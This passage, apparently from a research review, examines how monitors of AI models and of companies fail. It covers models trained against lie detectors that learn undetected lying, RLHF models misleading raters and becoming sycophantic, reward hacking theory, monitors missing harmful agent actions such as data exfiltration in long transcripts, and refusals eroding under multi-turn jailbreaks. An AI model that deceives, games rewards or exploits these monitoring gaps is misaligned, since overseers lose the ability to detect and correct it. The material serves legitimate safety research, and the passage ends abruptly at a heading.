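Training with a detector can also work. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a developer with a few expensive labellers who can recognise lies and many cheap ones who prefer a pleasing lie to the truth if they don't notice the lie. A lie detector trained on the expensive labellers' labels flags suspicious answers for them to review. The experiment simulated the labellers with a fixed rule that gave 2 points for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1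 for a detected lie, so the best possible strategy was to lie without being caught.

The detector was a probe, and its detection rate had a large effect on how often the trained model lied. The model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, was trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries several answers to each question and learns which ones score best. It lied in 8% of its answers when the probe caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the probe caught 57%. The change was abrupt, and below a detection rate of roughly 70% to 75%, more than 85% of the model's answers were lies.

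The detector's errors followed a pattern, which helps explain why it had to be so good. If it caught lies at random with probability d, a lie would earn 2 − 3d on average and the truth would earn 1, so honesty would earn more for any d above a third. The models needed a detection rate more than twice that to become honest. Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the original model's internal state, so the trained model could not escape through representation drift and could do so only by changing what it wrote.

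The model trained with the 57% detector lied most of the time, and nearly all its lies scored below the alarm threshold. Many of them still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught many lies but raised more false alarms. Counting alarms at the old threshold therefore overstates how much information the detector had lost.

Exploration also made a difference. Cundy and Gleave compared GRPO with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and never tries out its own answers. DPO kept lies below 25% at realistic detection rates. The model had little chance to discover which lies the detector missed, so it mostly learned the overall preference for truth or lies in the labels. However, DPO usually produces somewhat weaker models, which makes it less appealing to developers.

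Regularisation, which penalises a model for moving away from the original, can also keep it honest. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, strong regularisation brought lying close to zero, while weak regularisation led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. The strength of regularisation mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. A model that must stay close to an honest starting point has less freedom to adopt the unusual wording that gets past a detector.

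Weak regularisation may partly explain why Wong and colleagues saw so much evasion. Cundy and Gleave's model mostly told undetected lies when the regularisation coefficient was below 0.05, and their default was 0.1. Wong and colleagues used 0.001. The two sets of rewards have different scales, so the coefficients are not directly comparable, but the gap is large. Stronger regularisation slows the learning that developers want. Cundy and Gleave doubt that it is practical for the largest models, whose developers have been using less and less of it.

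Wong and colleagues cite *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), by Taufeeque and colleagues, as further evidence that training against a monitor can lead to either honesty or obfuscation, but they disagree with it about what causes representation drift. By their account, the earlier work found drift when training adjusted the model directly to lower the probe's score, whereas in their own experiments an ordinary penalty was enough to cause it. The earlier experiments also primed the model to hack, which could explain the difference.

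Penalty size and regularisation probably have to be considered together, since both had to be high enough in the probe experiments that Zhou and Tao describe. Wong and colleagues also found that a very large penalty can backfire, at least with weak regularisation. Cundy and Gleave varied the detector and the regularisation but kept the rewards fixed, so they did not test this. They also used a single dataset, in which every lie directly contradicted information the model had just received. Their threshold of 70% to 75% is therefore not a safe minimum for other detectors.

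### Human raters

Human raters become monitors under pressure in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and a reward model trained on their ratings supplies the reward. If people tend to approve certain wrong answers, training can favour those answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often 45 raters approved wrong answers from the same model before and after training. Some raters had three minutes to check an answer to a question about a long passage, which they could consult. Others had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests on it. The raters weren't told whether an answer came from before or after training. The table shows the results.

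| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

If a wrong answer counts as harm, the raters' detection rate fell from 59% to 35% in the first row and from 70% to 52% in the last. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

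A probing method that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on the programs in this study. A good score on planted misbehaviour may therefore be weak evidence that a probe can detect misbehaviour that emerges from ordinary training.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously criticized the question-answering result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained usually had no way to find the correct answer. The reward model did not see the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right.

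Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the original set-up and also found that the reward rose without any gain in accuracy. They then switched to a newer model, prompted it to reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but the original pattern also depended on other details of the set-up.

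Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper presented its training as standard, and most readers would not have guessed that the reward model usually lacked the information it needed. The study is better evidence of what happens when the reward model cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones than of what RLHF usually does.

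The critics changed only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the experiment with human raters. Their work shows that the training that misled Wen's raters was unusual, not that the raters were mistaken less often than reported. The programming result is more reliable. Training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have made the programs harder to read, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

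They also accept the general claim that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in released products that learned from users' feedback. Users often rate an answer by how it makes them feel, whereas paid raters usually have instructions and sometimes a source to check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. When one user claimed to be a god and a prophet, the model encouraged the belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how sycophancy can pass from people's preferences into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

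## Companies and officials who adapt to what is measured

Companies and officials can often read the rules to learn what is measured, whereas a language model in training discovers what its monitor rewards by trial and error. A factory owner knows which readings lead to a fine, and a mayor knows which figures the ministry checks. As Campbell's law predicts, they have a stronger motive to distort a report the more an overseer relies on it.

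### A report that people can inflate

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much an overseer should rely on such a report. In a simple case of their model, the report is

x = t + bg,

where t is the truth (say, how safe a factory is), g is the owner's skill at gaming, and b is the weight the overseer puts on the report. Gaming grows with b because a heavier weight makes each extra point on the report more valuable. Suppose t and g are unrelated, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

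The variance of x is then 1 + b², of which 1 comes from the truth. The report explains a share 1/(1 + b²) of the variation in the truth, and this share falls as the overseer relies on the report more. This loss occurs because owners inflate the report by different amounts. If they all inflated it by the same amount, the overseer could subtract that amount.

The economics paper *Muddled Information* (2019) finds that stronger incentives make people's actions reveal more about their ability to game a measure and less about what they would naturally do. When more observers can see those actions, the existing observers can also learn less from them. A safety score may therefore become less informative when insurers and investors start using it too.

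The overseer estimates the truth as bx. The average squared error of this estimate has two parts, one from the information that gaming has destroyed and one from using a weight b that doesn't suit the data.

| Weight b | Variation in the truth explained | Error from lost information | Error from unsuitable weight | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
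| 0.68 | 68% | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An overseer who studied the reports before they had any consequences would find that they matched the truth and choose a weight of 1. Once owners respond by gaming the reports, the overseer's error is as large as if the reports had been ignored. Re-estimating the weight from the new data gives 0.5. Owners game the reports less at that weight, so the next estimate is 0.8, and so on. The estimates settle at 0.68, which is the best weight for the data produced when it is in use.

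### Committing to react less

The overseer can do better by choosing a weight of 0.59 in advance and keeping to it. A weight of 0.68 fits the data perfectly, so lowering it slightly adds little error, and the resulting drop in gaming removes more. Moving from 0.68 to 0.63, for example, adds 0.010 to the error from an unsuitable weight but removes 0.034 from the error due to lost information. Lowering the weight below 0.59 would add more error than it removes.

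This commitment is hard to keep because, judging from the data, another weight will always seem better. With a weight of 0.59, an analyst who studies the reports will find that 0.74 would fit better and cut the error from 0.289 to 0.258. That is correct as long as owners do not react, but when they do, the error rises to 0.370. Further re-estimation then brings the weight back to 0.68.

Competition makes restraint harder still. Frankel and Kartik give the example of banks that use credit scores. A bank that deliberately underuses them loses out to its rivals, even if all banks would make better decisions by using them less. A regulator could require every bank to use them less.

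In this example, committing in advance reduces the error by only 9%. The gain can be much larger if the people with the worst records are also the best at gaming, which is plausible when both come from a lack of scruples. In an extreme case, an overseer who adapts after the fact does barely better than one who ignores the reports, while one who commits in advance makes almost no error.

The advice can also reverse. A heavier weight may be better if gaming skill is itself valuable, as when the ability to prepare for a test predicts success at university, or if the effort to raise the report does some good. The model also assumes that the response rises in a straight line with the report, whereas most safety monitors raise an alarm at a threshold, so its numbers do not apply directly to them. The point most likely to carry over is that an overseer with several measures should put relatively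 more weight on the ones that are hard to manipulate.

### Car emissions in the laboratory and on the road

Since 2009 the European Union has set limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured in a laboratory test. A car's CO₂ emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, so the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, can compare the official values with fuel records that drivers enter on a German website.

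The table shows how far average emissions on the road exceeded official values. It leaves out plug-in hybrids.

| Year of registration | Laboratory test | Road data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Drivers' records | 4% |
| 2009 | Old | Drivers' records | 18% |
| 2016 | Old | Drivers' records | 37% |
| 2018 | Old | Drivers' records | 33% |
| 2018 | New | Drivers' records | 8% |
| 2022 | New | Drivers' records | 14% |
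| 2021 | New | On-board meters | 17.7% |
| 2022 | New | On-board meters | 18.3% |
| 2023 | New | On-board meters | 19.2% |

Most of these figures come from *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026). The 33% comes from newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2024), and the 18% for 2009 follows from average emissions published by ICCT (2024). The methods differ slightly between editions, so small differences between rows mean little.

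A laboratory test cannot reproduce every road, driver and season, so some gap between its results and real driving is unavoidable. But that would explain a roughly constant gap better than one that grew ninefold in 15 years. *From Laboratory to Road* (ICCT, 2014) reported that manufacturers seemed to be using flexibilities that the old test permitted, but emphasized that this was not an accusation of wrongdoing. The gap was growing before the EU adopted its limits, which is not surprising, since official values also affect advertising and, in some countries, taxes.

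In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that some Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and fully ran the pollution controls only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

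### The new test and the on-board meters

The EU began replacing the old test in September 2017 with one that better represents real driving. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) quotes Peter Mock of the ICCT warning that the new test had its own loopholes, which could let the gap grow again. The ICCT estimates that the gap grew from 8% to 14% within four years.

The initial drop from 33% to 8% came largely from a change of scale. The new test gives values about 21% higher, so official figures moved closer to the road figures without any car burning less fuel. By ICCT's averages, a new car in 2022 officially emitted 118 grams per kilometre on the old test's scale but 162 on the road, a gap of 37%, the same as at the peak in 2016. Manufacturers still had the same incentive under the new test.

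Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry a meter that records their fuel use and distance travelled. Manufacturers collect the data during repairs and maintenance, or wirelessly from some cars. Díaz and colleagues analysed data from 7.8 million cars, and their estimates are higher than those from drivers' records. After changes in method, they now put the estimates from drivers' records at 11% to 12% for the same years.

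According to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, the manufacturers' association ACEA objected that drivers' records were not fully representative and that only on-board data could settle the matter. The on-board data partly support this objection, since they show that the records were unrepresentative, but in the manufacturers' favour. Díaz and colleagues suggest that this is because the records mostly leave out company cars.

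The rise from 17.7% to 19.2% is less certain than the size of the gap. The 2023 figure covers only 13% of that year's cars, and it would be between 22% and 23% without a correction for which models were in the sample. Early samples seem to overstate the gap. CarExpert's *The green tech thats more than three times dirtier* reports a gap of 23.7% for petrol cars in the first official data for 2021. The later and much larger sample gave 17.8%. But drivers' records show a similar upward trend, which makes the rise more likely to be real.

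Plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a battery or fuel, have a far larger gap between official and real-world emissions. It grew from 265% for cars registered in 2021 to 401% for those registered in 2023, so the newer cars emitted about five times their official value. This is mainly because the official formula assumes people drive on electricity much more than they do. The manufacturer gets credit for a low official figure whether or not the owner ever charges the car, even if nobody games the test.

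These gaps make the EU's progress look much greater than it is. Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2018 and 2023, average emissions of new cars fell by 28% officially but 15% on the road. Battery-electric cars account for almost all of the real reduction. Among other cars, emissions fell by 16% officially but 1% on the road.

The EU could use the on-board data to correct for this. The European Commission has to assess a mechanism that would adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030 if the gap grows, and Díaz and colleagues think one could start as early as 2027. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, announcing the rule in advance and keeping to it would help, but that may be difficult. The EU corrected the formula for plug-in hybrids in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027, but a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections, according to newmobility.news'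 *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026).

Fuel consumption meters in cars have been informative so far partly because manufacturers face no penalty for a bad reading. Once readings affect a manufacturer's results, the same company will build the meter, collect most of the data and benefit from a low figure. Fuel consumption over a car's whole life is much harder to manipulate than a short laboratory test, so the meters should stay informative for longer, but they will need independent checks. Field experiments with auditors and pollution monitors have tested changes to who collects the data and who pays for it.

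### Mortgage models and the loss of screening

A monitor can also fail because people stop doing something it never measured. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that this happened with US subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit histories.

Banks, investors and rating agencies used statistical models to predict which borrowers would default, meaning stop repaying. The models relied on hard information, such as a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. A loan officer can also learn things that outsiders cannot verify, which economists call soft information. For instance, the officer may learn that a borrower may soon lose a job or that an appraiser has overvalued the house.

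A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to pay for soft information. Investors who buy the loan can't check this information, so they price the loan using only hard information. Securitisation, the practice of selling loans on to investors, rose from about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Rajan and colleagues argue that lenders therefore stopped collecting soft information, and that the borrowers who got loans at any given credit score became riskier.

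An example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 20% of the applicants with a certain credit score are bad risks, who default half the time, while the rest default 5% of the time. If loan officers turn away three-quarters of the bad risks, 7.6% of the loans they make will default. If they stop screening, 14% will, even though the applicants and their scores are the same. Part of the default model's accuracy had come from the loan officers' screening, which its data did not record.

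Rajan and colleagues looked for signs of this in loans made from 1997 to 2006. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. This suggests that lenders had come to rely less on anything else they knew.

The researchers then fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold on about 35% of them, and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. For loans made in 2004, the model predicted that about 6% would default, but 13.9% did. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the predictions fell short for loans made in 2005 and 2006.

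| Year of loan | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Model refitted each year | Refitted, with later house prices included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Refitting the model on newer loans removed only about 40% of the error, because lending kept changing. Much of the remaining error came from falling house prices. But the model still predicted too few defaults when Rajan and colleagues gave it the actual change in prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known.

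Several other results support their explanation. A model fitted to the earliest loans predicted defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000 without consistent error, so such models do not always fail on new data. From 2003, the errors were larger for loans with little documentation of income or assets, where soft information matters most. These loans were in much the same neighbourhoods as fully documented ones, so local house prices are unlikely to explain the difference. Rajan and colleagues also considered whether borrowers had inflated their credit scores. Inflated scores should have dropped soon after the loan, but such drops were more common among borrowers with high scores, while the prediction errors were concentrated among those with low scores.

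The evidence is still indirect. Rajan and colleagues did not know what share of loans each lender sold, so they compared years in which much else in the mortgage market also changed. Soft information can't be observed in the data, so they inferred its loss from interest rates and defaults. Default models have also failed in periods when private securitisation hardly existed, so securitisation can't be the only cause of such failures. The 2009 paper makes a good case that it contributed to this failure. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (2015), adds that lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported characteristics even when unreported ones suggested a worse borrower.

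### Gaming an evaluation and degrading it

The lenders left the default models alone and neglected what the models did not cover. Volkswagen's software kept a test from measuring something it was supposed to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* describes these two kinds of behavior in AI agents as separate regimes. In the Goodhart regime, an agent accepts the evaluation as it is and moves effort from what the evaluation leaves out to what it covers. In the Campbell regime, the agent also works to reduce what the evaluation can cover, for example by producing work that is harder to assess.

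An overseer can improve results by measuring more in the Goodhart regime, but this may fail in the Campbell regime, because the agent can degrade the evaluation faster than the overseer extends it. Running Volkswagen's cars through the same laboratory test more often would not have helped. But the mortgage case shows that a signal can decay badly even when no one degrades the evaluation.

Wang and Huang present their results about the Goodhart regime as proofs. They assume that work has several qualities, that an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the work, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that the agent's effort is limited. They also assume, as a fifth axiom, that when an agent can combine tools, the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, because each pair of tools can interact.

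In Wang and Huang's model, the agent divides its effort according to a mixture of the evaluation's weights and the overseer's true weights. A number λ between 0 and 1 gives the evaluation's share. For a quality with true weight w, the agent's weight is λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it with weight r, and (1 − λ)w if the evaluation ignores it. They prove that qualities the evaluation ignores never get more effort than the overseer would want, and normally get less.

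The resulting loss depends on λ. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluation measures only one of them, at its true weight, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With λ at 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality, and the total value of its work is 5% below the best possible. With λ at 0.05, about 53% of the effort goes into the measured quality, and the loss is 0.03%. The distortion can therefore be negligible even when it is provably inevitable.

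### Testing the axioms

Wang and Huang say that no alignment researcher should be able to deny their axioms. Each axiom is plausible, but the proof also assumes that the evaluation gives some qualities no weight, which the axioms don't imply. Without that assumption, the evaluation could be a single score that added up every quality at its true weight. This score would satisfy the axiom about evaluations because it has only one dimension, and an agent that maximised it would do exactly what the overseer wanted.

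Wang and Huang discuss a version of this objection and reply that a single score controls only one direction of improvement. But the overseer's goal in their model is a weighted sum, so a single score with the right weights is enough. In practice nobody knows the true weights or can observe every quality, so most real evaluations probably neglect something. The problem is what they neglect rather than how few dimensions they have. An inspector who checks only a few randomly chosen qualities each time still gives the agent a reason to attend to all of them.

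The claim that neglect always causes a loss also has exceptions. An agent does no harm by ignoring a quality worth so little that even the overseer would spend no effort on it. Wang and Huang can rule out this case by assuming that the first bit of effort on any quality is extremely valuable, but they treat that assumption as optional.

Wang and Huang's result about tools has a similar gap. Given the fifth axiom and a fixed minimum cost for covering each quality, the share of qualities covered by evaluation approaches zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. They also conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit, but that does not follow. In the example above with λ at 0.5, increasing the number of equally important qualities from 2 to 100 while measuring only one reduces the loss from 5% to 0.5%, because the agent then puts only about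 4% of its effort into the measured quality. More tools could still be dangerous if one of the unmeasured qualities is the absence of a serious harm, but a count of uncovered qualities cannot establish that.

Wang and Huang explicitly present their claims about the Campbell regime as conjecture. They assume that evaluations cover less as agents become more capable, since more complex work is harder to assess. They conjecture that an agent below some threshold of capability puts all its effort into the work, while an agent above it also spends some effort on degrading the evaluation. They argue that extra effort on the work brings diminishing returns, so at some point the agent gains more by obscuring it. They have not shown in general that there is only one such point. They also conjecture that, just above the threshold, making an agent more capable could leave the overseer worse off.

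The evidence for the underlying assumption is mixed. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its less capable predecessor, as the assumption predicts. But Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor, so more elaborate work does not always leave a monitor with less information. Neither finding is evidence of a threshold, because a model can become harder to monitor without making any effort to evade the monitor. Volkswagen worked to defeat a test, but a company's decision to cheat depends on its technical ability, the cost of honest compliance and the likelihood of being caught. Wang and Huang suggest measuring how much manipulation occurs as capability increases, and they expect this to require sufficiently capable systems.

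## Signals missed in long records and by people who answer alarms

A monitor can fail even if nobody has tampered with the evidence. The program or person reading the record may overlook a clear sign of harm, or may be looking for a pattern that fits short examples but not long ones.

### Harmful actions in long transcripts

AI agents that write and run code can work for hours, and the transcript of one session often exceeds 500,000 tokens. Tests of the language models that monitor these agents rarely include transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens. In an experiment published in May 2026, researchers added harmless activity to transcripts and asked Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro whether each transcript contained a harmful action.

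One version of the test put a single conspicuous action, such as sending the user's data to an outside address, into a real coding session. The other used existing test transcripts in which an agent disabled a firewall. When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the firewall cases, the monitors missed them 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. No monitor caught every conspicuous action in the long sessions.

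These multiples are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A monitor that misses 1% of cases would miss 30% after a thirtyfold increase, while one that misses 40% can miss at most 2.5 times as many. An absolute figure is more informative. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the firewall case and 100,000 after it, a monitor that answered without first reasoning caught it only 5% of the time. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less.

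The researchers worded the instructions so that each monitor flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they did not measure this rate precisely. Some of the extra misses could therefore come from a higher threshold for flagging anything in a long transcript, rather than from a weaker signal. The harmful actions also took up only a short stretch of each transcript, so the experiment did not test harm spread over a whole session, which might be harder to detect.

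Several remedies helped in part. More reasoning usually raised the detection rate, though it did not help GPT-5.4 on the firewall cases. A reminder to look for harm, placed after each of the agent's actions, helped the monitor detect conspicuous actions but not firewall cases with 300,000 harmless tokens on either side. Training GPT-4.1 on artificial examples made it much better at finding similar examples but did not clearly improve its detection of the firewall cases.

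Running the monitor repeatedly during the session also helped, because a harmful action is then more recent when the monitor reads it. But more checks also produce more false alarms. If each check had a 2% false-alarm rate and the checks were independent, 50 checks would flag 64% of harmless sessions. Successive checks read mostly the same text, so the real figure would be lower, but the developer would still need a stricter threshold for each check. If the 50 checks were spaced evenly through an 800,000-token session and each reread everything up to that point, the monitor would process about 20 million tokens in total.

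### Monitors that become suspicious of everything

Long records can also cause false alarms. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested seven Claude models as monitors on transcripts of an agent that read a user's emails and paid her debts. The harmful transcripts contained a violation, such as paying the wrong person or breaking a spending rule, and the harmless ones were almost identical but had no violation. Each monitor gave a suspicion score from 1 to 5. When transcripts were longer than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors could score harmless ones as high as harmful ones, or higher.

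This fits the missed firewall cases. If a monitor can no longer tell two kinds of transcript apart, its instructions and threshold determine whether it flags too many or too few. The firewall experiment used instructions tuned to keep false alarms rare, so the monitor's reduced ability to tell transcripts apart showed up as misses.

Yang and colleagues propose having one model extract the relevant facts into a short ledger and another judge only the ledger. For transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens, this raised the average difference between the ratings of harmful and harmless transcripts from about zero to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation. However, the comparison favours the ledger because the extracting model had instructions written for the particular kind of violation, while the standard monitor was only asked to look for suspicious behaviour. Developers who don't know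 which violations to expect may gain less.

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to evaluate any transcript of up to 40,000 tokens in which the agent split up a prohibited payment, apparently because it took the task as a request to help with money laundering. The ledger avoided these refusals by using neutral instructions to extract facts. But a neutral list of payments sometimes left out what made them suspicious, and the judging model then gave them low ratings.

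### Do harm signals carry over to conversations?

Many detectors of harmful requests learn from single messages, although someone can pursue a harmful goal over a whole conversation. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested GradSafe, an existing detector, on 537 harmful dialogues written by people. GradSafe computes how a model's parameters would have to change to make it more likely to comply with a message, then compares that change with the one typical of known harmful requests.

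The AUC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations used for comparison were written by a language model, but 0.76 when they were 2,000 real chatbot conversations. A threshold that flagged 9% of the artificial conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. The first test was too easy because its harmless conversations were short, polished and about subjects such as cooking. The harmful dialogues were the same in both tests, so the difference is not decay over the course of a conversation. Some of the real conversations contained attempts at misuse that counted as harmless in the test, so the true false alarm rate is somewhat lower than 91%.

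The amount of text the detector read at once also mattered. On Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each of the user's messages alone and keeping the highest score gave an AUC of 0.81, while scoring them all together gave 0.74. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 51% of harmful dialogues with the first method and 32% with the second. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless text dilutes the signal. This explanation does not hold for Qwen2.5-7B, where the detector did little better than chance and scoring all the messages together worked slightly better than scoring them separately.

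GradSafe's AUC against automated attacks that approached their goal gradually was 0.50 for single messages and 0.31 for groups of three, so it ranked many attacks as less harmful than ordinary conversations. The attacks were not designed to evade it. GradSafe checked only the user's messages, but most of the harmful content was in the model's replies, so a monitor that also checked the replies would have had more harmful content to detect.

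Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested a different signal, the average difference between a model's activations in harmful and harmless conversations. In three small models, this signal generally separated new harmful and harmless cases better in late turns than in early ones. Separation was best when the model had the full conversation, whereas extra context had weakened GradSafe's signal on Llama.

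The two results are compatible. GradSafe compares conversations with a fixed pattern learned from single messages, while the clearest activation signal came from a pattern learned on conversations. Husieva and Alvarez also used harmless dialogues generated for the experiment, and GradSafe's results show how much such dialogues can inflate a detector's measured performance. Patterns learned from one attack method carried over only partly to others, so a probe trained on conversations could still miss an unfamiliar kind of attack.

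Husieva and Alvarez also compared the activation pattern for harm with the pattern that separated successful attacks from failed ones, which they treat as a rough indication of refusal. The two patterns had little in common. A model's activations may therefore still indicate that a conversation is harmful when the model complies, which would give a probe a usable signal after refusals have failed. The evidence is correlational, since they did not alter either pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

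### When refusals decline

A model's refusals are a safeguard, whereas a detector is a monitor, and either can weaken without the other. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured refusals by having one copy of a model persistently press another copy to fulfil a harmful request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled each reply as safe or unsafe, and the table shows the share labelled safe.

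| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline began around the model's second reply, which Salmani and Lewis call depth 3 or 4 because they count messages from both sides. It did not require more blatant requests. In the conversations where they compared the two sides, the share of the simulated user's messages that the classifier labelled safe generally rose, while the share of the model's replies labelled safe fell. Earlier concessions remain in the conversation and may make later ones more likely, but the experiment does not separate this from the effects of length or repetition.

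The classifier is also a detector, so a hostile conversation might make it more likely to label a harmless reply unsafe, but this is unlikely to explain the whole decline. If 90% of GPT-OSS-20B's final replies to the medical request had still been safe, the classifier would have had to mislabel about 69% of those safe replies to produce the 28% figure. Testing only two prompts is a more serious limitation, because they cannot show how common the decline is.

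*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) found no such erosion in Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. An attacking model pursued five harmful goals against each model for up to ten rounds, and three judges rated every reply without seeing the rest of the conversation. Four of the 15 attempts succeeded, three in the first round and one in the second. In the other attempts, the models refused more firmly in later rounds.

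The sample is too small to rule out erosion. Zero late failures in the 11 remaining conversations is compatible with a true late failure rate of up to about 24%. Each conversation ended when an attack succeeded, so the later rounds include only conversations in which the model had resisted until then, which partly explains a falling average score. The attacking model was also weak at sustained pressure. It had been trained on single messages, and in longer trial runs it drifted from its goal and began thanking the other model for its insights.

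Both studies may be right about the models they tested. Conversation length alone cannot explain the difference, because the open models had already declined sharply by their sixth reply. The newer commercial models may resist persistent attacks better, or the attacker in *ADVERSA* may have been less persistent.

The important quantity for safety is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer without raising an alarm. If the model refuses a share r of harmful requests and the monitor catches a share d of the unsafe answers, this share is (1 − r)(1 − d). With r and d both at 90%, it is 1%. If refusals fall to 40%, it rises to 6% with the monitor unchanged, and if the detection rate also falls to 50%, it reaches 30%. Stronger refusals would address the first change but would not restore the monitor's detection rate.

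### Alarms at the wrong time

A monitor may recognise harm too late to prevent it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore scores both whether a monitor raises an alarm and when it first does so. The benchmark has about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents. In some, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and in others, a harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool such as email.

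Each harmful transcript has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the final goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A first alarm between those messages gets full credit, but one at message 71 gets none because the attacker already has the passwords. By this standard, a monitor that reads only finished sessions would miss all such harm, though its alarms could still help people limit the damage or prevent it from happening again.

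On divided requests, the monitor with the best timing caught 93% of harmful transcripts with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, but its first alarm fell inside the window in only 50%. Nearly all the misplaced alarms were early, and many came during preparation that was not yet harmful. Accepting alarms up to four messages before the window raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

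Giving early and late alarms the same score hides a difference in their consequences. An early alarm interrupts the agent but can still prevent the harm, while a late one cannot. But an early alarm may also mean that the monitor is reacting to the subject of the conversation rather than to the agent's actions. Pramod and colleagues tested this with matching transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have begun the harm. Most monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts.

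Monitors handled a wider range of cases when they judged actions. On instructions that arrived through tools, a monitor that judged the tasks' intent was near chance, with an AUC of 0.52, while a version that judged the agent's current action reached 0.985. The timing scores are less certain than these figures because language models decided where the windows opened on divided requests. When 40 transcripts were labelled twice, the labels matched exactly only 67.5% of the time.

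### Alert fatigue in clinics

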